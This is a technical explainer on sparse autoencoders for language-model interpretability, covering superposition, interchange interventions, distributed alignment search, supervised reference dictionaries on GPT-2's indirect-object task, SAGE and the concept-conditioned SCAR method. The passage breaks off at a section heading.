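# Adding concept labels and interchange interventions to sparse dictionary training

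## Sparse dictionaries, interchange interventions and hybrid objectives

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers use SAEs to find out what a language model represents without naming it beforehand. In supervised methods, the researcher names a variable, supplies labels or carefully chosen pairs of prompts, and searches for the part of the network's state that carries that variable. These methods tend to locate a known variable better, but they cannot find one that nobody thought to name. Hybrid training objectives are meant to produce a single dictionary that locates known variables well and also reveals unnamed ones.

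### Activations, features and superposition

When a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). The activation has 512 entries, or neurons, in the small open model Pythia-70M and 4,096 in Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated properties, so a neuron rarely stands for one feature.

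The leading explanation is superposition, meaning that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction $w_i$ and the activation as a weighted sum of the features present, $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active at the same time. Rare features are seldom active together, so they interfere little. In the paper's opening example, a toy network is trained to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features are nearly always present, the network keeps the two most important ones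 at right angles and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which two on-off features are stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive value means the first feature is on, and a negative value means the second is on. This readout fails only when both are on and cancel to zero, which happens with probability $p^2$ if each is on independently with probability $p$. A linear readout of $h$ never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. Reading features out of superposition can therefore require a nonlinear step, which SAEs have.

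### The SAE and its loss

If activations really are sparse sums of unknown directions, then fitting sparse sums to a large sample of activations might recover the directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, followed this reasoning. In its general form the SAE computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c,$$

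where $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ its reconstruction, and $z$ a vector usually many times longer than $h$. Each entry $z_j$ is a latent. A row of the encoder matrix $U$ sets its value, and a column $D_j$ of the decoder matrix is the direction it writes. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. (Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix for both jobs, with the decoder as the encoder's transpose.) Training minimizes

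$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes most of them to zero. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the few largest latents on each input.

The loss contains an activation, its reconstruction and the latents, but not the prompt's text, the model's answer or any variable the model used to reach that answer. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) makes the resulting problem explicit: many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer the meaningful one. The sparsity penalty favours dictionaries with sparser latents, but the dictionary with the lowest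 penalty may not give each variable its own latent.

*Tree SAE* (2026) illustrates the common failures. In splitting, a dictionary has separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. In merging, a single latent represents "red triangle", even though "red" and "triangle" are independent concepts, because the sparsity objective favors one active latent over two. In absorption, a latent for female names stops activating on "Lily" because a separate latent already covers that name.

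The proof in *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows that absorption lowers the loss. In Shi and colleagues' version, feature 2 occurs only when feature 1 does, as "Lily" occurs only with "female name". Their directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular and of unit length, so the activation is always $0$, $w_1$ or $w_1 + w_2$. The construction uses two latents with encoder rows $u_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2$ and $u_2 = w_2$, and decoder directions $D_1 = w_1$ and $D_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1$, for some $\delta$ between 0 and 1. On the input $w_1 + w_2$, the latents take the values $1-\delta$ and $1$, and the reconstruction is $(1-\delta)w_1 + w_2 + \delta w_1$, which is exact for every $\delta$. The penalty on that input is $2-\delta$, which is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the general latent is inactive and the specific one writes both directions. The construction covers only one family of solutions and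 lets the decoder columns grow freely, so it does not prove that the best possible SAE always absorbs.

Trained dictionaries show this effect. Shi and colleagues report that in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent tracks words that begin with S quite well but stays off on "short", where a latent specific to that word carries the first-letter information. Merging is harder to judge because the model itself may merge two correlated properties, in which case a merged latent describes the model correctly.

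### Interchange interventions

Deciding such cases requires evidence about how the model uses its activation. Training a classifier to read a property off the activation doesn't provide this, because networks contain much readable information that doesn't affect their answers. Localization means identifying the part of the activation through which a variable affects the output. The standard test is the interchange intervention, in which we replace part of the activation on one input with the same part from another input and observe the output.

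*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on facts about cities and other entities, gives an example. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", which the model completes with "Europe". The source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". The experimenter runs the model on the source prompt, copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds the continent, and pastes it into the run on the base prompt. If that part does hold the continent, the model should output "Asia". Copying the whole activation might also produce "Asia", so a second check is necessary. After the same swap, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

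For an SAE, the part to swap is a set $F$ of latents. Cunningham and colleagues add only the difference that the swap makes,

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in F} \bigl(z_j^{\text{source}} - z_j^{\text{base}}\bigr) D_j ,$$

so whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place. Passing the whole activation through the SAE instead would mix its reconstruction error into the result.

Turning single swaps into a score requires a prediction for each pair of prompts. A causal model, which is a small explicit algorithm with named intermediate variables, supplies it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses addition with a carry. The base is 17 + 25, where the ones digits produce a carry of 1, and the source is 30 + 47, where the carry is 0. Running the algorithm on the base with the source's carry gives 32. Because 32 is the wrong answer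 to both sums, a network that outputs it after the swap has very probably had only its carry changed.

Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps whose output matches the prediction. Write $\mathcal{N}$ for the network, $\Pi$ for the swapped part, $\mathcal{H}$ for the causal model and $X$ for its variable. Over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of base and source pairs $(b,s)$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,s)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\bigr].$$

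The score means little without a baseline. In experiments on Alpaca, *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found that swapping along random directions scored about 0.50 for some causal models and 0.60 for others, since many swaps should leave the answer unchanged anyway. The choice of pairs matters for the same reason. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) uses 40 cities to build a balanced test, with 1,600 swaps aimed at the country and 1,600 aimed at the continent. The expected answer comes from the source when the prompt asks about the swapped attribute and from the base when it asks about the other one.

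### Distributed alignment search

Interchange accuracy can also serve as a training signal. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the subspace where swapping activations best reproduces the causal model's predictions. For one variable, it works as follows.

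1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and take the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at a chosen layer and token.
2. Rotate both with an orthogonal matrix $R$, which changes the axes and loses no information.
3. Overwrite the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
4. Rotate back and let the rest of the network run.
5. Measure the cross-entropy between the output and the causal model's counterfactual answer, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent.

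Only $R$ changes; the network and the causal model stay frozen. If the columns of $V$ are the $k$ directions that the rotation selects, steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$h' = h_b + VV^{\top}(h_s - h_b),$$

which has the same shape as the swap of SAE latents above. DAS, however, chooses its directions for their effect on the output.

The paper's toy network shows why the rotation matters. It computes "p and q" from two inputs coded 0 or 1. Its weights rotate the input vector by 20 degrees to give two hidden neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and it outputs true when $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the causal model predicts true when the base's first input is replaced with the source's. But copying neuron $h_1$ from the source gives $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, which is false, because each neuron mixes both inputs. Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees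 makes its first coordinate equal to the first input, so swapping that coordinate gives the predicted answer.

On a larger task, deciding whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of 1.00 for the two equality variables in the first layer of a trained network. A brute-force search for the best assignment of variables to groups of neurons reached only 0.60.

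A high DAS score needs careful interpretation. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with very wide hidden layers, accuracy rose above chance, because a large enough space of random mechanisms contains some that happen to work. In a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another, DAS found a subspace that scored perfectly for the relation between two words, but a further search split that subspace almost completely into the identities of the two words. DAS also requires the user to choose $k$, the size of the subspace, by hand. Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS, which learns this size together with the rotation.

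### Concept bottlenecks

Supervision can also go into the architecture. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict a set of human-specified concepts and then make the final prediction from those concepts alone. A bird classifier might score "red wing" and "hooked beak", and its last layer would receive only those scores. Rocchi and colleagues write the linear form with concept scores $\hat c = \sigma(W_c h + b_c)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes each score between 0 and 1, and prediction $\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(W_y \hat c + b_y)$. Joint training adds a loss on the final labels to a loss on the concept labels, which mark whether each concept is present.

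A concept bottleneck is attractive because a person can correct a wrong concept score and see how the prediction changes. But *Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that nobody can intervene on one concept in isolation if the final layer also has direct access to the input. Even without that access, *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that unintended information can leak through the concept scores themselves.

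Rocchi and colleagues show that the bottleneck and the SAE both learn a list of directions with non-negative coefficients, but differ in how training selects the list. The drawback of combining them is that an SAE with both labelled and unlabelled latents, by design, lets information bypass the labelled ones.

### The hybrid objective and where supervision enters

A hybrid objective adds one term to the SAE loss:

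$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{supervision}} .$$

With $\mu = 0$ this is an ordinary SAE. The supervision term can compare a concept slot, a latent reserved in advance for one concept, with that concept's label, or it can compare the model's output after an interchange intervention with the output that a causal model predicts. Satisfying the first does not guarantee the second, because a slot can match its label on every input and still have no effect on the model's output. The remaining latents, called free latents, receive no labels and are trained only by the first two terms.

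Training the dictionary on labels is one of three ways to add supervision. The mildest leaves the SAE unchanged and uses labels afterwards to choose among its latents. Huang and colleagues fit a sparse linear classifier for each attribute and keep the latents with large weights. Mueller and colleagues learn an on-off mask over the latents that maximizes interchange accuracy. *CASL* (2026), which works on image-generating diffusion models, fits a linear map from latents to human-defined concepts after the SAE is trained. Selection takes little compute and preserves the features the SAE found, but it cannot correct flaws in the dictionary. If absorption keeps the "begins with S" latent from firing on "short", a classifier cannot make it fire there; at best it can add the latent for "short" to the set.

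Supervision during training can change the directions an SAE learns. *AlignSAE* (2025) adds a cross-entropy loss that ties six slots to six relations, and applies the sparsity penalty only to the free latents. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps part of an SAE and trains a concept autoencoder alongside it. The training targets come from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, so the method needs no human annotation.

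The most heavily supervised methods replace the learned dictionary entirely with supervision. DAS uses counterfactual outputs for this. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) fixes the concept structure in advance and trains only a decoder. When earlier work has already identified a task's variables, as with working out who receives the gift in a sentence about two people, labels alone are enough to compute a dictionary.

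Both ends of this range already exist, so a hybrid must meet two requirements to justify its labels. First, it must localize known variables as well as supervised search does. Ordinary SAEs fall short of this standard; Mueller and colleagues found that DAS performed best and that SAE latents did no better than neurons. Second, its free latents must still find variables that nobody labelled, which DAS does not attempt. These requirements can conflict. A large $\mu$ may fit the dictionary to the labelled concepts at the expense of everything else, while a small $\mu$ may let a labelled concept remain in the free latents, so that swapping its slot changes only part of the information the model uses.

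## Building a supervised reference dictionary for a known task

Anyone who trains a hybrid dictionary needs something to compare it with. On a task with known variables, a dictionary computed from labels shows what a sparse dictionary can achieve. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) worked out how to build such a supervised feature dictionary and test SAEs against it. In a revised version published under the same title at ICLR, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) judged SAEs more favourably.

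### The indirect object task

The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, the repeated name, is the subject. A third attribute, position, is which of the two names comes first. The indirect object comes first in this prompt, so it has the ABB pattern. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to" has the BAB pattern.

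GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, does this well. On the test prompts of Makelov and colleagues, it predicted the right name about 91% of the time and gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject about 99% of the time. Their main measure is the logit difference, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two names. It averaged about 3.3, and it can detect effects too small to change the model's answer.

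Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the computation to 26 attention heads in seven classes. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query at the current token and a key at each token it can look back to, and it takes most from the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. In simplified form, the circuit works like this:

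1. Duplicate token heads detect the repeated name and write its identity and position into the model's running state.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the last token, where it lowers attention to the subject.
3. Name mover heads at the last token attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The full circuit also has backup heads that can compensate when others are disabled, so editing one head often reveals little. Makelov and colleagues instead edit a whole group of heads at once. Wang and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their account, but few behaviours of a real language model are understood this well. The task remains in use. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to audit GPT-2 Small on it.

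The circuit supplies the list of variables a supervised dictionary needs and a list of places to look for them. It is also a real test of disentangling, because many locations hold both the subject and the position, and the queries of one name mover, head 0 in layer 10, hold all three attributes.

### Averaging activations by attribute value

Let $h(p)$ be the activation at one location, such as one head's output, on prompt $p$. The supervised dictionary approximates it as a mean plus one vector for each attribute:

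$$\hat h(p) = \bar h + u_{\text{IO}=x} + u_{\text{S}=y} + u_{\text{Pos}=z},$$

where $x$ is the indirect object's name, $y$ is the subject's name and $z$ is ABB or BAB. To find the vectors, Makelov and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Generate prompts with known attribute values. They used 20,000 to compute the vectors and another 5,000 to validate them.
2. Record the activation on every prompt and average them all to get $\bar h$.
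3. For each attribute value, average the activations of the prompts that have it, and subtract $\bar h$. For the indirect object this gives $u_{\text{IO}=x} = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{IO}=x] - \mathbb{E}[h]$.
4. To change an attribute, subtract the vector for its old value from the activation and add the vector for its new value.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Ignore the subject, and suppose the indirect object is either Mary or John.

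| Indirect object | Position | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | ABB | (3, 1) |
| Mary | BAB | (3, −1) |
| John | ABB | (1, 1) |
| John | BAB | (1, −1) |

The overall mean is (2, 0). The two Mary prompts average (3, 0), so Mary's vector is (1, 0), and John's is (−1, 0). Changing Mary to John in (3, 1) gives (3, 1) − (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (1, 1), which is the activation for John/ABB.

If the data lacks the John/ABB prompt, Mary still averages (3, 0), but the only remaining John prompt is (1, −1), so the same edit gives (3, 1) − (3, 0) + (1, −1) = (1, 0). The name is right, but the position is halfway between ABB and BAB because John now occurs only with BAB, so John's average includes the effect of BAB.

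Least squares repairs this. Instead of averaging for each attribute separately, it chooses all the vectors together to minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \Bigl\lVert h(p_k) - \bar h - \sum_i u_{i,\,v_i(p_k)} \Bigr\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $v_i(p_k)$ is the value of attribute $i$ on prompt $k$. At the optimum, each vector is the average of what remains after subtracting the other attributes' vectors. In the example, the two BAB prompts differ only in name, which fixes the change from Mary to John at (−2, 0), and the edit gives (1, 1) again. Makelov and colleagues sampled their attributes independently, so plain averages worked well for them, but they recommend least squares in general.

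Least squares can't separate attributes that always vary together. If only Mary/ABB and John/BAB remain, the data don't determine which part of the difference comes from the name. The usual minimum-norm solution divides it equally, and the edit gives (2, 0). SAEs have the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together. The builder of a supervised dictionary can at least write the missing prompts.

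With plain averages, including an irrelevant attribute does little harm if there is enough data, because the vectors for an attribute that no linear classifier could read from the activation shrink to zero as the data grow. But redundant attributes distort the reconstruction. Listing the name twice in the four-prompt example would add Mary's vector twice and reconstruct (3, 1) as (4, 1).

Makelov and colleagues also tried describing each prompt by its first, second and third names, but this approximated the model's behaviour poorly. This is likely because position depends on whether the third name matches the first or the second, and a sum of one vector per name cannot express a match. When they instead joined each name with its position, the dictionary mostly reproduced the vectors of the simpler scheme.

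### Three tests for a dictionary

The tests apply first to the supervised dictionary, to check that the chosen attributes fit the model, and then to SAEs. Makelov and colleagues trained one set of SAEs on activations from the task's prompts and another on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

**Sufficiency and necessity.** For sufficiency, the experimenter replaces the activations in a group of heads with their reconstructions and checks how much of the logit difference survives. For necessity, the experimenter removes the reconstruction and leaves only the mean and the reconstruction error, $\bar h + (h - \hat h)$. If the dictionary captured everything relevant, performance should fall as far as it does when the mean alone replaces the activation. With $L$ for the average logit difference,

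$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\lvert L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{removed}}\rvert}{\lvert L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{clean}}\rvert}.$$

If the clean value were 3.3, the mean alone gave 0.3, and removing the reconstruction gave 0.6, the score would be 0.9. The comparison uses the mean rather than zero because the mean preserves what all the prompts share, such as grammar. Supervised dictionaries did well on both measures. SAEs trained on the task came next, and SAEs trained on web text did notably worse. A good score doesn't show whether the dictionary separates the attributes, because it measures the reconstruction as a whole.

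**Sparse control.** The second test measures whether an edit changes one attribute and leaves the others alone. Each edit is compared with an interchange intervention, which swaps in the entire activation from a prompt that differs only in that attribute. Edit accuracy is the share of prompts on which the edit and the swap produce the same next token. In the preprint, Makelov and colleagues report over 80% agreement for supervised edits, each of which removes one vector and adds one. Edits to the subject are hard to judge because the unedited model often agrees with the swap nearly as well.

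An SAE has no latent labelled "indirect object is Mary", and it may spread that fact over several latents. The test therefore allows any exchange of up to $k$ latents, removing some that are active on the original prompt and adding some that are active on the counterfactual prompt, to bring the activation as close as possible to the counterfactual one. Finding the best exchange is computationally intractable in general, so the test uses a greedy search, run separately for each prompt.

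Counting latents is not enough, however. An SAE could have one latent for every combination of names and position, about 93,000 in this dataset. Exchanging a single latent would then make any edit, yet the dictionary would have separated nothing. To catch this, the authors also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit throws away. With $D_j$ as latent $j$'s decoder direction and $c$ as the decoder's constant term, its weight is

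$$w_j = \frac{(z_j D_j)^{\top}(\hat h - c)}{\lVert \hat h - c\rVert_2^2}.$$

The weights of all active latents sum to 1, so an edit that removes a total weight near 1 has replaced almost everything.

The preprint tested the task-trained SAEs with 2, 4 and 6 changed latents. These SAEs could edit position and, to a small extent, the indirect object, though they needed more changes than the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 or more changed latents for a noticeable effect, and their edits sometimes removed almost the entire reconstruction. As a control, the preprint also trained SAEs on the task with their decoder directions frozen at random starting values. These did much worse than the ordinary task-trained SAEs and about as well as the SAEs trained on web text.

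**Interpretability.** The last test asks whether a latent's activity matches a property that a person can name. Precision is the share of the latent's active prompts that have the property, recall is the share of prompts with the property on which the latent is active, and the F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

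A score of 0.8 guarantees that both are at least 0.67. The candidate properties included single names, names at a given position, groups of names and the gender usually associated with a name.

Both sets of SAEs contained many latents with scores above 0.8, and their meanings fitted the known roles of the heads. One latent was active when the indirect object's name began with E, and on ordinary web text it was active just before words beginning with E. In the task-trained SAEs, edits restricted to high-scoring latents worked almost as well as unrestricted ones. The SAEs trained on web text were harder to control and again needed many changes, even though many of their latents had clear meanings.

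Supervised vectors pass this test by construction, so Makelov and colleagues used a harder one. They split each attention score into dot products between the vectors in the query and the vectors in the key. Most of these were close to zero, and most of the exceptions were the ones expected from the circuit. Unexpectedly, head 0 of layer 10 lowered attention to the indirect object as well as to the subject, so only position distinguished the two. A dictionary built from known variables can therefore still reveal something new about how the model uses them.

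### Occlusion and over-splitting

The SAEs showed two faults on that same head. One is feature occlusion, the tendency of an SAE to learn latents for one attribute and miss another in the same activation whose vectors are slightly smaller. Removing either the indirect object's name or the subject's name from the head's queries changes the logit difference by about 0.5, but the SAEs found latents for most indirect objects and for very few subjects.

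Makelov and colleagues checked whether poor training settings were the cause. They trained SAEs with up to 8,192 latents on 100,000 prompts, more than there are possible attribute combinations, and varied the sparsity penalty a hundredfold. In the best cases, about 85% of the 216 names had a latent that identified them as the indirect object with an F1 score of at least 0.5. At most 22 names had such a latent for the subject.

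The supervised vectors suggested a cause, since those for indirect objects were somewhat longer than those for subjects. To test this, the authors subtracted a fraction $\alpha$ of the indirect object's vector from every activation,

$$h_\alpha(p) = h(p) - \alpha\, u_{\text{IO}=x},$$

and trained new SAEs on the result. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, latents for indirect objects disappeared and latents for subjects appeared. The subject information had been available all along. A toy dataset of random vectors with the same difference in average length produced a similar pattern when the authors required F1 scores of at least 0.9, though the effect faded at lower thresholds.

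The SAE loss gives some reason to expect occlusion. For a single isolated direction of length $r$, a dedicated latent with a unit-length decoder column lowers the loss by $(r - \lambda/2)^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the reduction is 6.25 for a direction of length 3 but only 4 for one of length 2.5. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest dictionaries had far more latents than the roughly 500 vectors in the supervised dictionary, so they had room for both attributes. Occlusion is an encouraging fault for a hybrid objective because the variable the SAE misses is still present and affects the output, and simple averaging with labels finds it.

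Over-splitting is the opposite problem, in which an SAE uses many latents for one simple attribute. Position has only two values, but the SAEs used ten or more latents to represent it in the same queries. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with the same position. These sets barely overlapped, and none had an evident meaning of its own. SAEs trained from different random starts or on different data found position latents that resembled each other more than chance would predict, so overfitting to one training run doesn't fully explain the splitting.

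More data may not help either. Makelov and colleagues built a toy dataset of two overlapping clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The natural dictionary has two latents, one pointing at the centre of each cloud. For every sparsity penalty they tried, a dictionary of 1,000 suitably scaled random latents achieved a lower loss than this one, even with unlimited data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues theoretically that sparse features are easier to recover when they do not overlap, which partly explains why specialized latents absorb general ones.

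Over-splitting is less clearly an error than occlusion because, as the paper concedes, a two-valued position attribute may not belong to the sparsest description of the model's state. Over-splitting still makes editing harder, because a user who wants to change the position must first work out which of the split features is active.

### What changed between the preprint and the conference version

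The preprint concluded that both sets of SAEs fell short of supervised dictionaries, but it used standard SAEs with little tuning. The follow-up paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, acknowledges that the first evaluations were mostly exploratory and were not meant to get the best performance out of SAEs.

The later experiments combined a better training schedule, more careful selection of SAEs for editing, and two newer architectures. A gated SAE computes whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. A top-k SAE keeps only the k largest latents, and the experiments used k = 3 to match the task's three attributes. Each edit could then exchange only two latents, the same limit as for a supervised edit.

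Under these conditions, Makelov and colleagues found that standard SAEs still performed markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, while gated and especially top-k SAEs came close to it. The published comparison covers edits to the indirect object and to position.

| Dictionary | Training data | Vectors or latents changed | Result of editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Labelled task prompts | 2 | Over 80% agreement with the full swap |
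| Standard SAE | Task prompts | 2 to 6 | Works for position, weakly for the indirect object |
| Gated or top-k SAE | Task prompts | 2 | Close to supervised |
| Standard SAE | Web text | Often 32 or more | Noticeable effect only with large changes |

An SAE can therefore learn usable units for this task without labels, so the preprint's conclusion about task-trained SAEs no longer holds. Its conclusion about SAEs trained on general text still holds, and a second experiment in the conference version extends it to top-k SAEs. The experiment used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The prompts introduced a child who loves one kind of animal and one sport, and ended with "really loved both". Swapping in the whole activation from a prompt with a different animal made the new animal the top-rated one 77.1% of the time, compared with 73% for the supervised edit. Top-k SAEs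 trained on the general story data did not match the supervised edit, even when eight latents were changed.

Even the favourable result depends on considerable knowledge of the task. The training prompts differ mainly in names, position, objects and places, which makes the relevant directions easy to find. The limit of three active latents came from the known number of attributes. The search for latents to exchange uses the counterfactual activation, which is the target of the edit, and can pick different latents for every prompt. Choosing latents by their F1 scores for the old and new attribute values instead matched supervised editing less closely.

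A hybrid method should therefore be compared with a gated or top-k SAE trained on the same prompts, because outperforming a standard SAE on task data may only show that the baseline was old. Dictionaries trained on general text have the clearest room for improvement and are also the most likely to contain variables nobody thought to label. Occlusion and over-splitting are less settled, because the evidence for both comes from standard SAEs.

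### SAGE and larger models

The procedure described so far relies on years of work on one circuit in one small model. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) automated two of its demanding steps: finding where the attributes are and training an SAE for every location.

To find the locations, they take 250 pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and estimate how much each connection between attention heads contributes to the difference in output. Swapping every connection in turn would be slow. Attribution patching replaces the swaps with a linear estimate. For a connection carrying $e_{\text{clean}}$ on one prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the other, the change in the logit difference $L$ is roughly

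$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}.$$

SAGE averages the gradients from the two prompts to improve the estimate, then checks the highest-scoring connections by replacing their activations with the mean. It computes least-squares dictionaries at the surviving locations from 10,000 prompts.

SAGE also needs only a handful of publicly available SAEs to cover all the heads, because it uses SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running sum to which every head adds its output. Such an SAE should contain directions for anything important that a head contributes. SAGE runs the SAE and keeps the active latents whose directions align best with the output of the head under study. It then refits their strengths by least squares to reconstruct that output.

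On the indirect object task with ten names, SAGE's supervised dictionaries scored above 0.95 for both sufficiency and necessity, and their edits succeeded over 90% of the time. Two SAEs trained on general text, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, did much worse. For the subject and the position, exchanging even 16 latents had no significant effect on the model's predictions.

Venhoff and colleagues then tested Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B (a Google model with about 2 billion parameters) on an induction task, in which the model must continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt. Supervised edits succeeded over 80% of the time in all three. In Gemma, exchanging 16 latents raised the success rate for one group of edits from zero to between 40% and 50%, and the larger SAE did better than the smaller.

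These results agree with the earlier finding about general-text SAEs, but they don't measure SAE quality alone. The SAEs' training data never included a head's output on its own, so some of their failures may come from the reconstruction method. Automatic site selection can also change what an edit does. At some of the sites that SAGE found, editing the subject pushed the model towards a generic word such as "the". Venhoff and colleagues attribute this to the edit weakening the inhibition signal instead of replacing it.

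### Limits of the reference

With SAGE, users don't need to know where a circuit is, but they must still name the variables and write prompts that vary them independently. Makelov and colleagues took their variables from the published circuit. Most behaviours have no published circuit, and all the tasks above use rigid sentence templates. The work can be easier if the user cares about only one variable at one place. On a task about completing a span of years, Makelov and colleagues studied only the two-digit starting year in the outputs of seven heads. Exchanging two latents of a standard SAE trained on that task matched the full swap 90% of the time, compared with 38% for no intervention.

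People choose the attributes, and the model may represent the task using different ones. A network might represent "Mary" as a large vector for female names plus a small correction. It might also use a latent for each of many overlapping pairs of names, so that two active latents together identify one name. Either scheme could support good editing, even if its latents look nothing like the supervised vectors. The sparse control test therefore measures only how well the latents support editing, regardless of what they mean. It still counts only edits to the chosen attributes, so organizing a dictionary around some other useful variable doesn't improve its score.

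The supervised dictionary is also not an upper limit, because DAS can find better directions. The dictionary is computed with averages and least squares, which fit the activation rather than the model's output.

Finally, each supervised vector enters at a fixed strength. This works for names, which are either in the sentence or not, but would work poorly for sentiment, since a review can be mildly or strongly positive. SAGE relaxes this constraint by fitting a separate weight for each vector on each activation.

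## Tying a labelled concept to a chosen latent

In the indirect object task, SAEs missed the subject's name even though the activation contained it and the model used it. The most direct remedy is to reserve a latent for the missing concept and add a classification loss that makes this latent follow a label. *SCAR* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) did this for toxic language, and later work has done it for two dozen concepts in one dictionary.

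### SCAR: one slot and one label

SCAR stands for Sparse Conditioned Autoencoder. It is an SAE attached to one layer of a frozen language model, with its first latent set aside as a concept slot. Write $a_0 = U_0 h + b_0$ for the slot's pre-activation, the number that the encoder computes before the activation function decides whether the slot is on. If the label $y$ is 1 for toxic text and 0 for harmless text, the conditioning loss is the cross-entropy

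$$\mathcal{L}_{c} = -\,y\log\sigma(a_0) - (1-y)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(a_0)\bigr),$$

where the sigmoid $\sigma$ squeezes the pre-activation to between 0 and 1. Training adds this to the reconstruction error with equal weight.

Suppose the pre-activation $a_0$ is 2.0. The sigmoid turns it into 0.88, an estimated 88% probability that the text is toxic. If the label $y$ is 1, the loss is $-\log 0.88$, or about 0.13. If the label is 0, the loss is $-\log 0.12$, or about 2.13. The gradient with respect to $a_0$ is $\sigma(a_0) - y$, so training pushes $a_0$ up when the label is 1 (gradient magnitude 0.12) and down when the label is 0 (magnitude 0.88). Because the loss uses the value before the activation function, it can also correct a slot that is currently off.

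Härle and colleagues trained the SAE on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web with toxicity scores between 0 and 1. They gave every token the label of its whole prompt and oversampled the rarer class. The SAE read activations from layer 25 of Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 32 layers.

SCAR compares its SAE with one trained without the conditioning loss. Decision trees needed up to 98% fewer nodes to detect the concept when given the conditioned latents. The paper also tests steering, which means changing a latent to push the model's output towards or away from a concept. Steering with the unconditioned SAE made the text collapse, while SCAR's conditioned latent could be steered by factors from −100 to 100 without this happening. But factors that large take a latent far outside its usual range, so they reveal little about how much the latent matters on ordinary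 text.

### M-SCAR and G-SAE: several slots

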